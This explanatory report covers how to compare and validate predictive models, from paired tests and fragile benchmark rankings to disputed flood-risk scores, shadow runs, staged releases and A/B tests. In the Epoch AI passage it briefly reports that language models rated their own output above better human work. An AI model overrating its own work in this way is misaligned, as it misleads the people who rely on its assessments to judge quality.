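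The 95% confidence interval for model A's lead over model B runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points. If the company has neither model yet and they cost the same, it should choose A, because A is more likely to be the better one and is unlikely to be much worse. If it already uses B and switching is expensive, a possible gain of one point may not justify the change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need to test the models on about 5,500 cases.

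The same method works for price predictions. For each home, testers subtract one model's absolute error from the other's, then calculate the average difference and its standard error. If mistakes have different costs, they should compare the cost of each model's prediction for each home instead. Homes in the same town are related cases, so when 2,000 homes come from 40 towns, it is safer to average the differences within each town and treat the 40 averages as the data.

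### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a company tests 20 models, each of which is right on exactly 90% of all possible cases. On 2,000 test cases, each model's score has a standard error of 0.67 percentage points, so some models will score above 90% by luck and some below. If their test errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, or about 91.3%. The winning model's expected score on new cases is still 90%.

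Different models' errors on a shared test set usually aren't independent. In the paired example, A and B made many of the same mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.63. If all 20 models overlapped that much, the winner would look about 1.1 standard errors better than it is. This overestimate is also smaller when some models really are better than others, because luck then has less influence on which one wins.

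Choosing the model with the highest score is still sensible, but that score is no longer a fair estimate of its performance. The company should test the winner again on fresh cases, along with its current system, and apply its acceptance criterion to that result. It can set these cases aside before the comparison starts or wait for next month's outcomes.

Picking the best of several results can also bias a comparison. If analysts try 19 versions of their own model against one outside model of equal quality, their best version would lead by about 1.8 standard errors by chance, assuming independent test errors. Picking a separate winner for each market creates the same problem. If 25 AVMs, each with a true P10 of 85%, value 100 recent sales in one county, the best would appear to have a P10 of about 92%, again assuming independent errors. AVMetrics recommends choosing AVMs by county, property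 type and price tier, and sells tables for this purpose. Kennedy's evidence that models have real local strengths is plausible, but a lender should check that choosing models from such a table beats using the single best model on the next quarter's sales.

Every reuse of a test set allows more selection of this kind, though the harm can be smaller than expected. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a photograph collection that researchers had used for years to compare models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in much the same order, and Recht and colleagues attributed the fall to slightly harder photographs rather than to reuse. However, the original test set had 50,000 images, and luck would affect the results far more if a hospital repeatedly compared models on the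 same 50 sepsis cases.

### Tuning and baselines in published comparisons

Researchers have often compared well-tuned new models with weak old ones. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 new methods for recommending products and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Properly tuned simple methods, such as suggesting what similar customers bought, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

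In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared a one-layer linear model with several elaborate neural networks, and the linear model outperformed them on all nine data sets. Newer networks have since beaten it, so the result gives little reason to reject neural forecasting models today. It is still a good reason to ask a vendor which simple model it tried and how thoroughly it tuned that model.

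Companies can now use benchmarks for much of the work of comparing models. *TabArena* (2025) is a continually updated benchmark for tabular data. It tested 16 kinds of model on 51 data sets, chosen from 1,053, in about 25 million runs that took some 15 years of computing time. The usual advice for tabular data had long been to use gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. *TabArena* found that some deep-learning models now do as well or better, as do pretrained models on small data sets. The deep-learning models caught up only when they had more computing time and several tuned versions of each were combined. A company that tries such a model once with its default settings may therefore wrongly conclude that the trees are better. Keeping the trees may still be the right choice for a company that lacks the computing time for tuning.

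The leads at the top of such rankings are often very small. Oh (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed ten public rankings as they stood in 2025, including *TabArena* and TSFM-Bench, a comparison of forecasting models. For every pair among the top models, Oh checked whether the one with the better average beat the other on more than 60% of the data sets, whether its average lead exceeded 0.2 standard deviations of the differences between data sets, and whether it kept its lead no matter which fifth of the data sets was removed.

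| Ranking | Data sets | Lead of first over second | Pairs with a significant difference | Pairs failing at least one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TabArena*, yes-or-no outcomes | 30 | 0.09% | 44% | 61% |
| *TabArena*, several categories | 8 | 0.46% | 7% | 59% |
| *TabArena*, numerical outcomes | 13 | 1.41% | 38% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 0.74% | 58% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 1.32% | 65% | 75% |

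The two forecasting rows cover the same models and data sets. Squaring the errors gives a few large misses much more weight. In a typical pair of models compared this way, the one with the better average beat the other on only 54% of the data sets. A company has to decide which error measure matches its costs before it can say which model is ahead.

A lead can be real even if it fails one of Oh's checks. A model that loses on half the data sets can still be slightly better on average, and worth choosing for that reason. The high rate for numerical outcomes may also be partly due to Oh's use of average errors, since a data set measured in dollars can outweigh one measured in percentages. *TabArena* avoids that problem in its own ranking by rating models on how often they beat the others. The results are still strong evidence against choosing a model just because it ranks first instead of third.

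### Why public rankings may not settle the choice

A public ranking averages results over other people's data, so it may not show which model is best for a company's own table. If one model is better on short tables with many missing values and another on long, clean ones, their order in the ranking depends on how many tables of each kind the organisers included. In forecasting, Roque and colleagues (2025) found that a developer could have made 46% of the methods they studied look like the best by reporting only four well-chosen data sets.

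Adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't necessarily make comparisons less fragile. On a 57-subject exam for language models, Oh found about the same share of fragile comparisons with seven subjects as with all 57. Comparisons were most fragile among the top ten models, which are the ones a buyer is most likely to be choosing between. Some organisers now publish margins of error, and those for the forecasting benchmark *fev-bench* show that the leading models often can't be told apart.

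A benchmark may also rank models under conditions that differ from the product's. *TabArena* covers small and medium-sized tables whose cases are independent and come from the same source, so it doesn't measure which model predicts best for next year's customers. A pretrained model may have been trained on some of the test data.

Two models with nearly equal overall scores can differ widely on a particular company's work. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", the research group Epoch AI (November 2026) tested six recent language models on tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Because these tasks come from one research group, another company might find a smaller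 gap or the opposite order, so it has reason to run its own test.

A model can outperform the other candidates by a wide margin and still fail the acceptance criterion. In Epoch's tests, none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any of the tasks. The models also rated their own output above better human work, so a company shouldn't use a candidate model as a grader.

Public rankings are still useful for drawing up a shortlist. Oh accepts that average scores help identify good models, and a company that ignored them would have to test dozens of models itself. The company can also look up results on the data sets most like its own, because *TabArena* publishes its metadata and code. It should then choose between the three or four remaining models by testing them on a few thousand of its own cases.

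### Cost, speed and stability

When two models are nearly equal in accuracy, other differences can decide between them. In the paired example, A makes one fewer error per 100 predictions than B. If an error costs the company $5, A is worth 5 cents more per prediction, with a confidence interval of −1 to 11 cents. If A costs 8 cents more per prediction than B, the company should buy B unless it has better evidence for A. Each model's cost should include retraining, the staff who handle declined cases, and any data the company would have to buy for it.

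Speed is best measured under the product's conditions, because an average can hide long delays. Suppose a model answers in half a second 98% of the time and takes 20 seconds otherwise. Its average is under a second, but if a web page requests ten valuations at once and the delays are independent, about 18% of visitors will wait 20 seconds. If the product can't work with such delays, speed is a requirement rather than a tie-breaker.

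A model is stable if its output doesn't change much unless the facts do. One measure in AEI's test of five AVMs, which Wierks describes, was how often a value jumped by at least 10% and then moved back by at least 5%. A home that went from $400,000 to $440,000 and then to $418,000 would count. Two AVMs with the same average error can differ greatly in stability. On a website, such swings mainly confuse owners, but a lender can lose money on them because borrowers who can see the estimate and choose when to apply will tend to apply when it is too high.

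## Modelled numbers that can rarely be checked

On November 14, 2025, Zillow stopped showing climate risk scores on its listings. According to *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings* (Brown, 2025), the change affected more than a million homes for sale. The scores came from First Street, a company that estimates how exposed each American address is to flooding, wildfire, wind, heat and poor air quality, and grades each hazard from 1 to 10. A price estimate can eventually be checked against the sale price, but a home's annual chance of flooding can never be observed, because in any year the home either floods or doesn't.

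Zillow acted after complaints from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service (CRMLS), which runs one of the databases that supply Zillow's listings. CRMLS's chief executive, Art Carter, told Inman that entire neighbourhoods were given a 50% chance of flooding that year and a 99% chance within five years, though they had not flooded in 40 or 50 years. Estate agents complained that the scores hurt sales, and homeowners found no way to challenge them. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit against First Street quotes the company's policy of not changing scores over individual disputes. Owners who buy a full report can correct the details of their house for their own use, but the public score stays the same.

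The scores may well have affected sales. Nilsen reports in *The real estate industry is pressuring Zillow and other sites* that Zillow found 52% of homes listed in June 2024 with a high flood risk had sold by the following March, compared with 71% of low-risk homes. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as insurance costs. An experiment by the property website Redfin is better evidence. RISMedia reports that when Redfin showed flood risks to millions of users, high-risk homes sold for about 1% less.

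First Street's chief executive, Matthew Eby, defended the accuracy of its data and said that buyers without it were "flying blind". He added that agents had not objected when homes were selling easily. Redfin kept the scores but removes them if a seller says they are inaccurate, according to Real Estate News' *Why did Zillow remove climate data from its home listings?* (2025). Realtor.com first promised to look into the complaints. By early 2026, both Redfin and Realtor.com let sellers opt out or limit what appears (Business Report's *How climate risk scores are causing friction in the US housing market*). Zillow still links to First Street's website.

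Nebraska sued First Street in August 2026 and Florida followed on October 23, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026). Florida alleges that the company's home risk scores are based on flawed science. Nebraska accepts that every prediction model makes errors, but accuses First Street of hiding the limits of its own. The financial data company MSCI has bought First Street.

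### What a dry record proves

If a home has the same chance p of flooding each year, and the years are independent, its chance of staying dry for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Annual flood risk | Dry for 5 years | Dry for 30 years | Dry for 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 74% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 21% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 3% | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |

Thirty dry years are therefore weak evidence against a moderate risk. If a buyer initially thought 1% and 5% equally likely, the dry record would raise the probability of the lower figure only to about 78%.

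Carter's objection is much stronger because it concerns far higher risks. Forty dry years all but rule out a constant risk of 50%. First Street could reply that the risk was lower before the climate changed, but Carter says most of the predictions had stood unchanged for almost five years, so nearly all the neighbourhoods given a 99% chance of flooding in that time should have flooded.

Carter picked out the dry neighbourhoods afterwards, which weakens this argument. If a correct model gave a 99% risk to 1,000 unrelated neighbourhoods, about ten would stay dry, and anyone searching for mistakes would find those ten. A fair test counts every neighbourhood that received the same prediction, and Carter gave no such count. "Flooding" can also mean different things. First Street scores a building's exposure to water, not the likely damage (Carrier Management, 2025). If two feet of water surrounds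 a house whose ground floor is three feet up, that counts as exposure, but the owner may not remember it as a flood.

A home that stays dry in an extreme storm is better evidence about its flood score than one that stays dry through quiet years. The Nebraska complaint describes a house in Asheville, North Carolina, that First Street rated 10 out of 10 for flood risk. It stayed dry during Hurricane Helene, which destroyed homes across the city, though that doesn't prove the house could never flood. First Street then wrote to the owners that the house was in an area of "known limitation" in its model, and withdrew the rating. The letter shows that First Street was less confident in the score than buyers could have known.

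### Why thousands of homes may count as ten

Pooling many homes can make up for short records if the homes flood independently. If 10,000 such homes each have a 1% annual risk, about 100 should flood each year, with a margin of error of about 20. A single year would then be enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

But one storm can flood thousands of homes together. If ρ is the correlation between any two homes' outcomes in a given year, n homes contain about as much information about the average risk as this number of independent homes:

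n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 homes are equivalent to about ten independent homes. Thirty years of records therefore provide about 300 independent observations, and the standard error of an estimated 1% risk is 0.57 percentage points, too large to reliably distinguish 1% from 2%. Adding more homes in the same city barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed one divided by the correlation, which is ten. A company learns more by adding homes in cities that aren't hit by the same storms.

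Insurers face the same shortage of evidence when they estimate a once-a-century loss, which has a 1% chance of being exceeded each year. A 50-year record has a 61% chance of containing no such year. Older losses are of limited use because they involved different buildings, prices and flood defences. Wing, Lehman and colleagues point out in *U.S. Flood Risk in the Anthropocene* that this scarcity of observations is why people need flood models.

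Even a large national test of calibration can't establish that a stated 5% risk is right for a particular house.

### Tests against past disasters

Developers can use a past storm or fire as a held-out test if it played no part in building or adjusting the model.

Eby's defence used an event of this kind, the Eaton Fire near Los Angeles in January 2025. First Street had rated more than 90% of the homes that burned as being at "severe" or "extreme" risk, while California's map had put only 21% of them in its "very high" zone. These figures measure sensitivity, the share of burned homes that each map had flagged. Eby did not say how many homes with the same ratings survived, and a map that marked every home in the region as extreme would have scored 100%. To compare the two maps fairly, testers would have to set both to flag the same number of homes. The comparison also covers only one fire,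 and the homes that burned in it don't count as separate events.

Insurance claims cover more events. Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm (2026) compared seven models with claims from the federal flood insurance programme in *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models*. They reported that three models came within about 4% of past losses, while First Street's damage estimates were roughly twice as high as the claims implied. Nebraska's lawsuit relies on this result. However, the journal now carries a notice that Dusseau and colleagues have reported errors in their data and methods, and it is reviewing a major correction. Neither figure is a sound basis for choosing a model until that review is finished.

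The comparison would have limits even without the errors. The programme uses the three closest models to set its prices, so their developers may have adjusted them to fit its claims. Claims also come only from people who bought flood insurance, which is a version of the selective-labels problem that lenders face. Verisk, which sells one of the three models, advises insurers to compare models with their own past losses, but acknowledges that it is difficult to match a model to claims from a single event.

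### Water depth and wrong addresses

A flood-loss model estimates in stages how much rain falls or how high a river rises, how deep the water gets at an address, and how much damage that depth does to the building. Few homes have a record of repeated losses against which to check the loss estimate, but gauges and watermarks show how deep the water got during a flood. Testers can compare these depths with the model's to find out whether an error comes from the damage estimate or an earlier stage.

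A model can predict flood depth accurately and still get the loss wrong. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) asked 13 vendors, including First Street, to assess the same 100 properties in Britain, mainland Europe, the United States and Asia. In GARP's *A Risk Professional's Guide to Physical Risk Assessments* (2025), the vendors' average damage estimates rose sensibly with their average depths, but individual vendors disagreed considerably about how much damage a given depth would do.

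The inputs are easier to check than the final number, and some of the mistakes are basic. GARP accidentally left a minus sign out of a Scottish property's coordinates, which placed it in the North Sea. Some vendors queried the location or used the address instead, while others returned hazards for the open sea. Another vendor placed a well-known Boston shop on a similarly named road in Atlanta. According to the Nebraska complaint, the flood score for a New Hampshire home linked to a report for a different address. First Street corrected the address after a newspaper asked about it, and the score fell from 9 to 7.

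A company can check a location, a floor height or the position of a stream without waiting for a flood. These checks won't validate the model's probabilities, but they will remove some errors that better flood science can't fix.

### How far flood models agree

Models often disagree about individual properties. GARP compared eight vendors' estimates of the damage in 2030 from a flood with a 1-in-200 chance of occurring in a given year. Correlations between pairs of vendors ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. For some properties, one vendor found high exposure and another found none. GARP calls its results indicative because vendors normally discuss such work with a client at length, but here they answered a single questionnaire.

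*National‐scale flood hazard data unfit for urban risk management* (Schubert, Mach and Sanders, 2024) compared First Street's data with a detailed model from the University of California, Irvine. According to the Nebraska complaint, the paper found a 24% chance that the two models agree on whether a property is at risk. Bloomberg compared First Street's flood estimates for Los Angeles with Irvine's and found a 21% match. If the 24% figure means that both models flagged 24% of all the homes flagged by either model, and each model flagged the same number, about 39% of the homes on one list were also on the other. That overlap is better than chance for a rare hazard, but too low for a buyer to treat either list as settled.

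*Estimates of present and future flood risk in the conterminous United States*, an earlier comparison, was more favourable to national models, reporting that one achieved about 90% of the skill of local models built with detailed data. Both findings can be true, because Schubert and colleagues found that national models are less accurate in cities, where drains, walls and small differences in height determine where water goes.

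When two models disagree about a home's risk, at least one is wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right. Suppose two models each misjudge 20% of homes. If their errors are unrelated, both will misjudge the same 4% of homes. If half of each model's errors come from the same faulty elevation map, that overlap rises to about 11%. Models that share elevation data, rainfall records or climate projections can therefore agree on a wrong answer.

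Disagreement between vendors is most useful when a company can trace its cause. GARP asked every vendor to use the same climate scenario, but their assumed warming by 2100 ranged from 3.2°C to 5.7°C. The Investor Leadership Network has since traced other differences to modelling choices. A buyer can ask each vendor about these choices and rerun the comparison with matching assumptions, but vendors may refuse. When the nonprofit CarbonPlan asked nine companies for a small sample of their estimates, only two took part.

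### How Florida reviews hurricane models

Florida has a more demanding way to examine assumptions. Its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers. Insurers that use a model to justify hurricane rates in Florida must use one the commission has accepted.

The commission publishes standards for a model's meteorology, statistics, treatment of building damage, insurance calculations and software. A developer submits evidence that its model meets them, and a team of specialists examines the model in detail, including code and data the developer does not make public. The commission votes on each standard, and a model must meet all of them.

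Developers have to compare the hurricanes their model simulates with past hurricanes that reached land, and its modelled losses with insurers' actual losses. Other checks don't require historical data. For example, expected losses must not rise when a building is stronger, and they must fall when the policyholder's deductible goes up. A model that fails such a check is faulty whatever the true risk is. A similar check might have caught the Asheville score, since some neighbouring homes on lower ground had lower flood scores. Neighbours' scores can differ for good reasons, such as a wall or a drain, but the developer should be able to name the reason.

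Florida's review can't establish that a model's estimate of a once-a-century loss is right. Accepted models can give different losses for the same houses because the historical record is consistent with several reasonable assumptions. Independent experts do examine the models' secret parts during the review, which websites and home buyers can't do. But the review covers models used for insurance rates, and a website doesn't need this approval to display a risk score.

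### Advertising sales that nobody observes

Some modelled numbers can't be checked, no matter how long a company waits. For example, an attribution model estimates how many sales an advertisement caused. If a customer sees an advertisement and buys a coat, the company's records show the sale but not whether the customer would have bought the coat anyway.

Unlike with floods, a company can choose at random who sees an advertisement. Suppose a shop shows one to a million of its two million customers, chosen at random. If 11,000 of them buy, compared with 10,000 of the others, the advertisement caused about 1,000 sales, with a margin of error of about 280. An attribution model that attributes 4,000 sales to it overstates its effect about fourfold.

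*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports experiments in which eBay switched off some of its search advertising. When eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name, nearly all the visitors who would have clicked those ads arrived through unpaid links instead. A model that credited the ads with those visitors' purchases would have greatly overstated the sales they produced.

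Experiments don't always give a precise answer. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large experiments and found that the typical confidence interval for the return on spending was more than 100 percentage points wide. Purchases vary so much between customers that even an experiment on millions of people may not show whether a campaign paid for itself. Each experiment also tests only the campaigns it includes, so a company that uses an attribution model for hundreds of campaigns should run experiments on a varied sample of them to see how far off the model is.

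Redfin's randomised experiment on flood scores measured how buyers react to a stated risk, but not whether that risk was accurate.

### Fair uses and honest displays

A flood score can reasonably prompt a buyer to get an insurance quote, ask about past floods and find out how high the ground floor is. These steps cost little and provide information the model may lack. An insurer or bank with homes in many regions can also use such scores to estimate its total exposure, because some errors cancel out across homes. It should still allow for errors that affect all the homes in the same way.

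The score alone is a poor basis for refusing a loan or cutting an offer. When First Street released its flood scores in 2020, the Association of State Floodplain Managers similarly warned against using them as the only source for decisions about a single property.

Sellers can fairly object that they lose money from errors in the scores that they can't correct. On a $400,000 house, a 1% lower price is $4,000. But omitting a correct warning can cost buyers money too. If a flood would do $50,000 of damage, a buyer unaware of a 5% annual risk takes on an expected loss of $2,500 a year. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, warns in the Claims Journal article that lawsuits like Florida's could discourage companies from publishing climate risk data at all, and notes that scientific models can disagree without anyone intending to deceive. Zillow told a court that the scores were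 "not a statement of verifiable fact", but it had shown them alongside facts such as the number of bedrooms. It would be better to keep the scores and stop presenting them as measurements.

A website should first state which event the number describes and over what period. A 1% annual chance that water reaches the building amounts to a 26% chance over a 30-year mortgage, and neither figure is the chance of serious damage. If credible models give annual risks from 0.5% to 5%, the site should show that range rather than one vendor's figure. Where the developer knows its model works badly, as in Asheville, the site should show no score and explain why.

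CRMLS would accept scores from 1 to 10 if no probabilities appear beside them. Leaving out the probabilities avoids false precision but makes the model harder to challenge. If First Street had not published its figure of a 50% annual risk, Carter could not have argued that it was implausible. A site could instead show the score with a broad probability range that readers can understand and researchers can test.

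Redfin removes a score at the seller's request. This helps owners whose scores are wrong, but owners with correct high scores have just as much reason to ask, so buyers can't tell what a missing score means. Letting owners appeal by correcting the location, floor height or flood defences, and then recalculating the public score, would fix errors without hiding accurate warnings.

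## Live trials, independent review and the decision to release

A test on past cases can measure how accurate a model's predictions are, but not whether using them improves outcomes. An accurate sepsis alert doesn't help a patient if nurses ignore it or doctors have already started treatment. To find out whether a model helps, a company has to try it in real use, which it can do in stages to limit how many people a bad model affects. The company also has to decide who may approve the release, because the team that built the model has an interest in releasing it.

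### Shadow runs

A shadow run feeds live data to a model but keeps the output away from anyone it could affect. Tufts Medicine and Mass General Brigham tested the second Epic sepsis model this way.

Shadow runs are good at revealing differences between the test data and the live feed. Companies often use one program to calculate a model's inputs for training and another in the product. Suppose the training program leaves a missing blood pressure blank, while the live one records it as zero. The model will then classify healthy patients with missing readings as dangerously ill, and no test on the training program's data will reveal the fault. In *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 paper from Google, Breck, Cai and colleagues recommend saving a sample of live inputs and checking that the training program calculates the same values. They report that such mismatches had caused problems for many Google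 teams, but that few teams tested for them.

A shadow run also measures the model's speed, the number of alerts it would send, and its accuracy on current cases. The Epic model flagged about 14% of stays at Tufts, so a similar hospital would need about 2,850 stays to collect 400 flagged ones. Accuracy is easier to measure at this stage than after release, because a silent alert can't prompt treatment that prevents the predicted outcome.

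A shadow run can't reveal effects that depend on people seeing the output. If a home-buying company calculates offers but never sends them, it can't learn which owners would accept, so it won't detect adverse selection.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the new model first handles a small share of cases, perhaps 1%, while the old model handles the rest. Engineers call this first stage a canary. The company raises the share as long as nothing goes wrong. With automatic rollback, software returns all cases to the old model if a chosen measure crosses a limit. Breck and colleagues advise operators to practise rolling back in normal conditions, so that they know it works before an emergency.

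Suppose a website makes a million predictions a day, and users report 1% of them as wrong. If the new model first handles 1% of the predictions, it will make 10,000 a day, which should produce about 100 reports, give or take about 20. If the new model doubles the rate of reports, the company will notice within a day. If it produces only a tenth more, or 110 reports in a day, the company can't distinguish the increase from chance. The company can therefore use a small first stage to detect breakdowns, but not slight declines in quality.

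At Google, Breck and colleagues found that canary releases caught models that the servers couldn't load or that produced invalid numbers, although earlier tests would have found many of these faults with less effort. Teams mostly used canaries when their release software made it easy. One team without such software tried a canary once and found it so painful that they said they would never do it again.

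Automatic rollback can respond only to what the software can measure quickly. Sale prices arrive months after a valuation, so a valuation product must rely on signs such as missing inputs, slow responses, or an unusual number of estimates that jumped by more than 10%. Rollback also doesn't undo what the company has already done. Zillow could have switched back to an older pricing model in minutes and would still have owned 9,790 homes. When actions are hard to reverse, the company should limit the money at stake in each stage as well as the share of cases.

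### Randomised tests

A randomised test, which software companies call an A/B test, assigns users to the old or new version by chance. With enough users, the two groups are alike in everything else, so a clear difference in results must come from the version. This is the only one of the three live methods that can reliably measure whether using the prediction improves anything.

The difficulty is that most improvements are small. Let p be the current rate of some outcome, such as the share of visitors who buy, and let d be the smallest change the company wants to detect. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many users:

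16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Detecting a rise from 5.0% to 5.1% therefore takes 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.001², or 760,000 users per group. The last column of the table assumes a website with 100,000 new visitors a day, split equally between the versions.

| Rise to detect | Users per group | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% to 5.05% | 3,040,000 | 61 |
| 5.0% to 5.1% | 760,000 | 15 |
| 5.0% to 5.25% | 121,600 | 2.4 |
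| 5.0% to 5.5% | 30,400 | 0.6 |

Halving the change a trial must detect quadruples the number of users it needs. Even a 0.1-point rise could be worth a lot, since it would mean 100 more sales a day on this website.

A company can often reduce the number of users a test needs by counting only those for whom the two models give different results. Suppose the old and new models recommend different products to 15% of visitors. The other 85% see the same page in both groups and add only noise. If the whole 0.1-point rise comes from the 15%, the rise among them is 0.67 points, and the test needs only 17,100 such users per group. To find them, the website has to run both models on about 114,000 visitors per group, compared with the 760,000 needed when all visitors are counted.

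Testers also have to decide in advance when to stop. If they check the result ten times during the test and stop as soon as it is significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%.

A change can do serious harm even if a trial finds no significant effect. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a tool that suggests code to programmers as they type. In one test, GitHub removed a 200-millisecond delay before some suggestions appeared. Programmers accepted 4.7% fewer suggestions, with a margin of error of 11.9 points, so the true effect could have been anything from a 17% fall to a 7% rise. GitHub kept the delay. If a release rule requires only "no significant harm", a harmful change can easily pass when the test is small. It is safer to require that the confidence interval exclude any harm the company couldn't accept.

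A randomised A/B test can be worse than an offline test at picking the better of two models. An offline test scores both models on the same cases, so they share many of the same errors. In an A/B test, each model gets different users, so one can look better by chance. Konishi (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, finds that A/B tests can choose the worse model more often for this reason, and proposes a way of analysing them that restores the shared errors. This advantage of offline tests matters only if they measure something close to what the company wants.

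### Randomised tests in hospitals

Hospitals have fewer cases than websites. A trial would need about 20,400 sepsis patients in each group to detect a fall in their death rate from 15% to 14%. The whole Tufts study contained 1,049 stays with sepsis.

Randomising patients on the same ward is also hard, because a nurse who responds to alerts for some patients may start watching the others more closely. Trials therefore usually randomise whole wards, which provides less information from the same number of patients. If a trial covers 20 wards with 1,000 patients each, and the correlation between outcomes on the same ward is just 0.01, the 20,000 patients provide as much information as about 1,800 independent ones.

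Such trials are still possible. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that switched on a sepsis alert in random order across 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alert. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and confusion, not machine learning.

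This is better evidence that sepsis alerts can save lives than any AUC. It doesn't show that Epic's model would save lives in an American hospital, where staffing and usual care may differ. It also doesn't show that a more accurate alert would save more lives, because part of the benefit may have come from making staff check their patients. A hospital that can't run its own trial can reasonably use evidence like this, together with a shadow run on its own patients.

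### Offline gains and business gains

Better offline scores do not reliably lead to better business results, so companies still need live tests. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) studied the travel website Booking.com, which had about 150 models in use. It covers 23 comparisons between a new model and one that had already proved its value in a randomised test. For each comparison, the paper set the change in the offline score against the change in a business measure, such as the share of visitors who book. The correlation was −0.1, as Data Science Central's *Surprise* reports, so the size of the offline gain was almost no help in predicting the size of the business gain.

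With only 23 comparisons, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.3, so a modest positive relationship is possible. Chance errors in the business results also pull the correlation towards zero. Since every new model was compared with a good one, the study doesn't show that Booking.com could have used a bad model without losing bookings.

The study gives plausible reasons why a better model might not help. One model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked on them to compare, which improved the model's score, but having so many near-identical choices put them off booking. More complex models can also be slower. The blog post *150 successful machine learning models* (acolyer, 2019) describes an experiment in which Booking.com deliberately made its pages about 30% slower, which reduced its conversion rate by about 0.5%.

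Accurate predictions can annoy people. PhocusWire describes a Booking.com test of a feature that showed business travellers the room a model expected them to choose. One group saw the usual page, a second waited for the calculation but saw no prediction, and a third saw the predicted room. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the delay. The model picked the right room 75% of the time, but travellers hated the feature, and the result was clear within a day.

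Later evidence from Amazon is much more favourable to offline tests. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of models that rank search results. They mixed each pair's results into a single list and counted the purchases from each model's results, a method that needs far fewer users than an A/B test. The best offline measures matched the live result on which model was better in 94% of pairs, and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant live difference.

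The offline measures that agreed best with the live result scored the models on recorded purchases, which Amazon also counted in the live test. Measures that used estimated purchase probabilities agreed with the live result in only 62% to 75% of pairs. The Amazon and Booking.com results are compatible because Amazon asked which of two models would win at one task, while Booking.com compared the sizes of gains across many different products.

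An offline gain can also improve one business result and worsen another. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested five settings of one recommendation model at the German retailer OTTO, across about 26.5 million displays of recommendations. A 1% gain in an offline measure of predicted clicks was associated with 0.9% more clicks but 0.2% fewer purchases per click. OTTO sold more overall because the extra clicks outweighed the lower purchase rate. The relationship may not hold for other models, since all five settings came from the same one.

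AI agents now produce candidate models faster than companies can test them live. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes agents that redesign recommendation models. In about 25 days, 560 of 636 experiments beat the company's existing model offline, though many started from a version that already beat it. One design raised the AUC from 0.774 to 0.779, but reviewers then found that its predicted probabilities were too high in live use. The five most recent releases all improved business results in live tests, but the article doesn't give the share of candidates that failed live.

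A sensible procedure is to filter candidates by offline scores and make the final decision on live results. *AutoLR* (2026), another system for automated model research, promotes a candidate only if its combined offline score improves and no protected measure falls by more than a set amount. A/B tests then measure business outcomes, such as the total time people spend on the service. *Normalized Entropy or Apply Rate?*, written at the job site Indeed after its teams had used conflicting rules, similarly recommends deciding on product results while making sure that the model's accuracy doesn't get worse. It also warns that applications can rise because job seekers are having a bad experience and keep trying, so a live test can mislead if it counts the wrong thing.

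A company can also test how closely its model's offline score tracks business results such as sales. Breck and colleagues suggest releasing a deliberately worsened model to a small random group of users. If sales don't fall, a slightly better score probably won't raise them much either. This test is reasonable for product recommendations but not for sepsis alerts, where a worse model could harm patients.

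### Google's release checklist

*The ML Test Score* is a checklist of 28 tests, seven each on data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. The tests include comparing the model with a simpler one, checking its quality for important groups of users, and making sure operators can roll it back. A team gets half a point for a test it runs by hand and documents, and a full point for one that runs automatically.

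The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, and anything above 5 is exceptional. A team with 6 points for data, 5 for its model, 7 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring scores 1, which on the paper's scale means the system may have serious holes in its reliability. An average would be 4.75 and would hide the weak monitoring, which could let a failure go unnoticed.

Breck and colleagues used the checklist in interviews with 36 Google teams. One team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that created its model's inputs. Another realised that it could not tell if its worldwide service was making poor predictions in a single country. In a survey, no more than 80% of teams used any one test.

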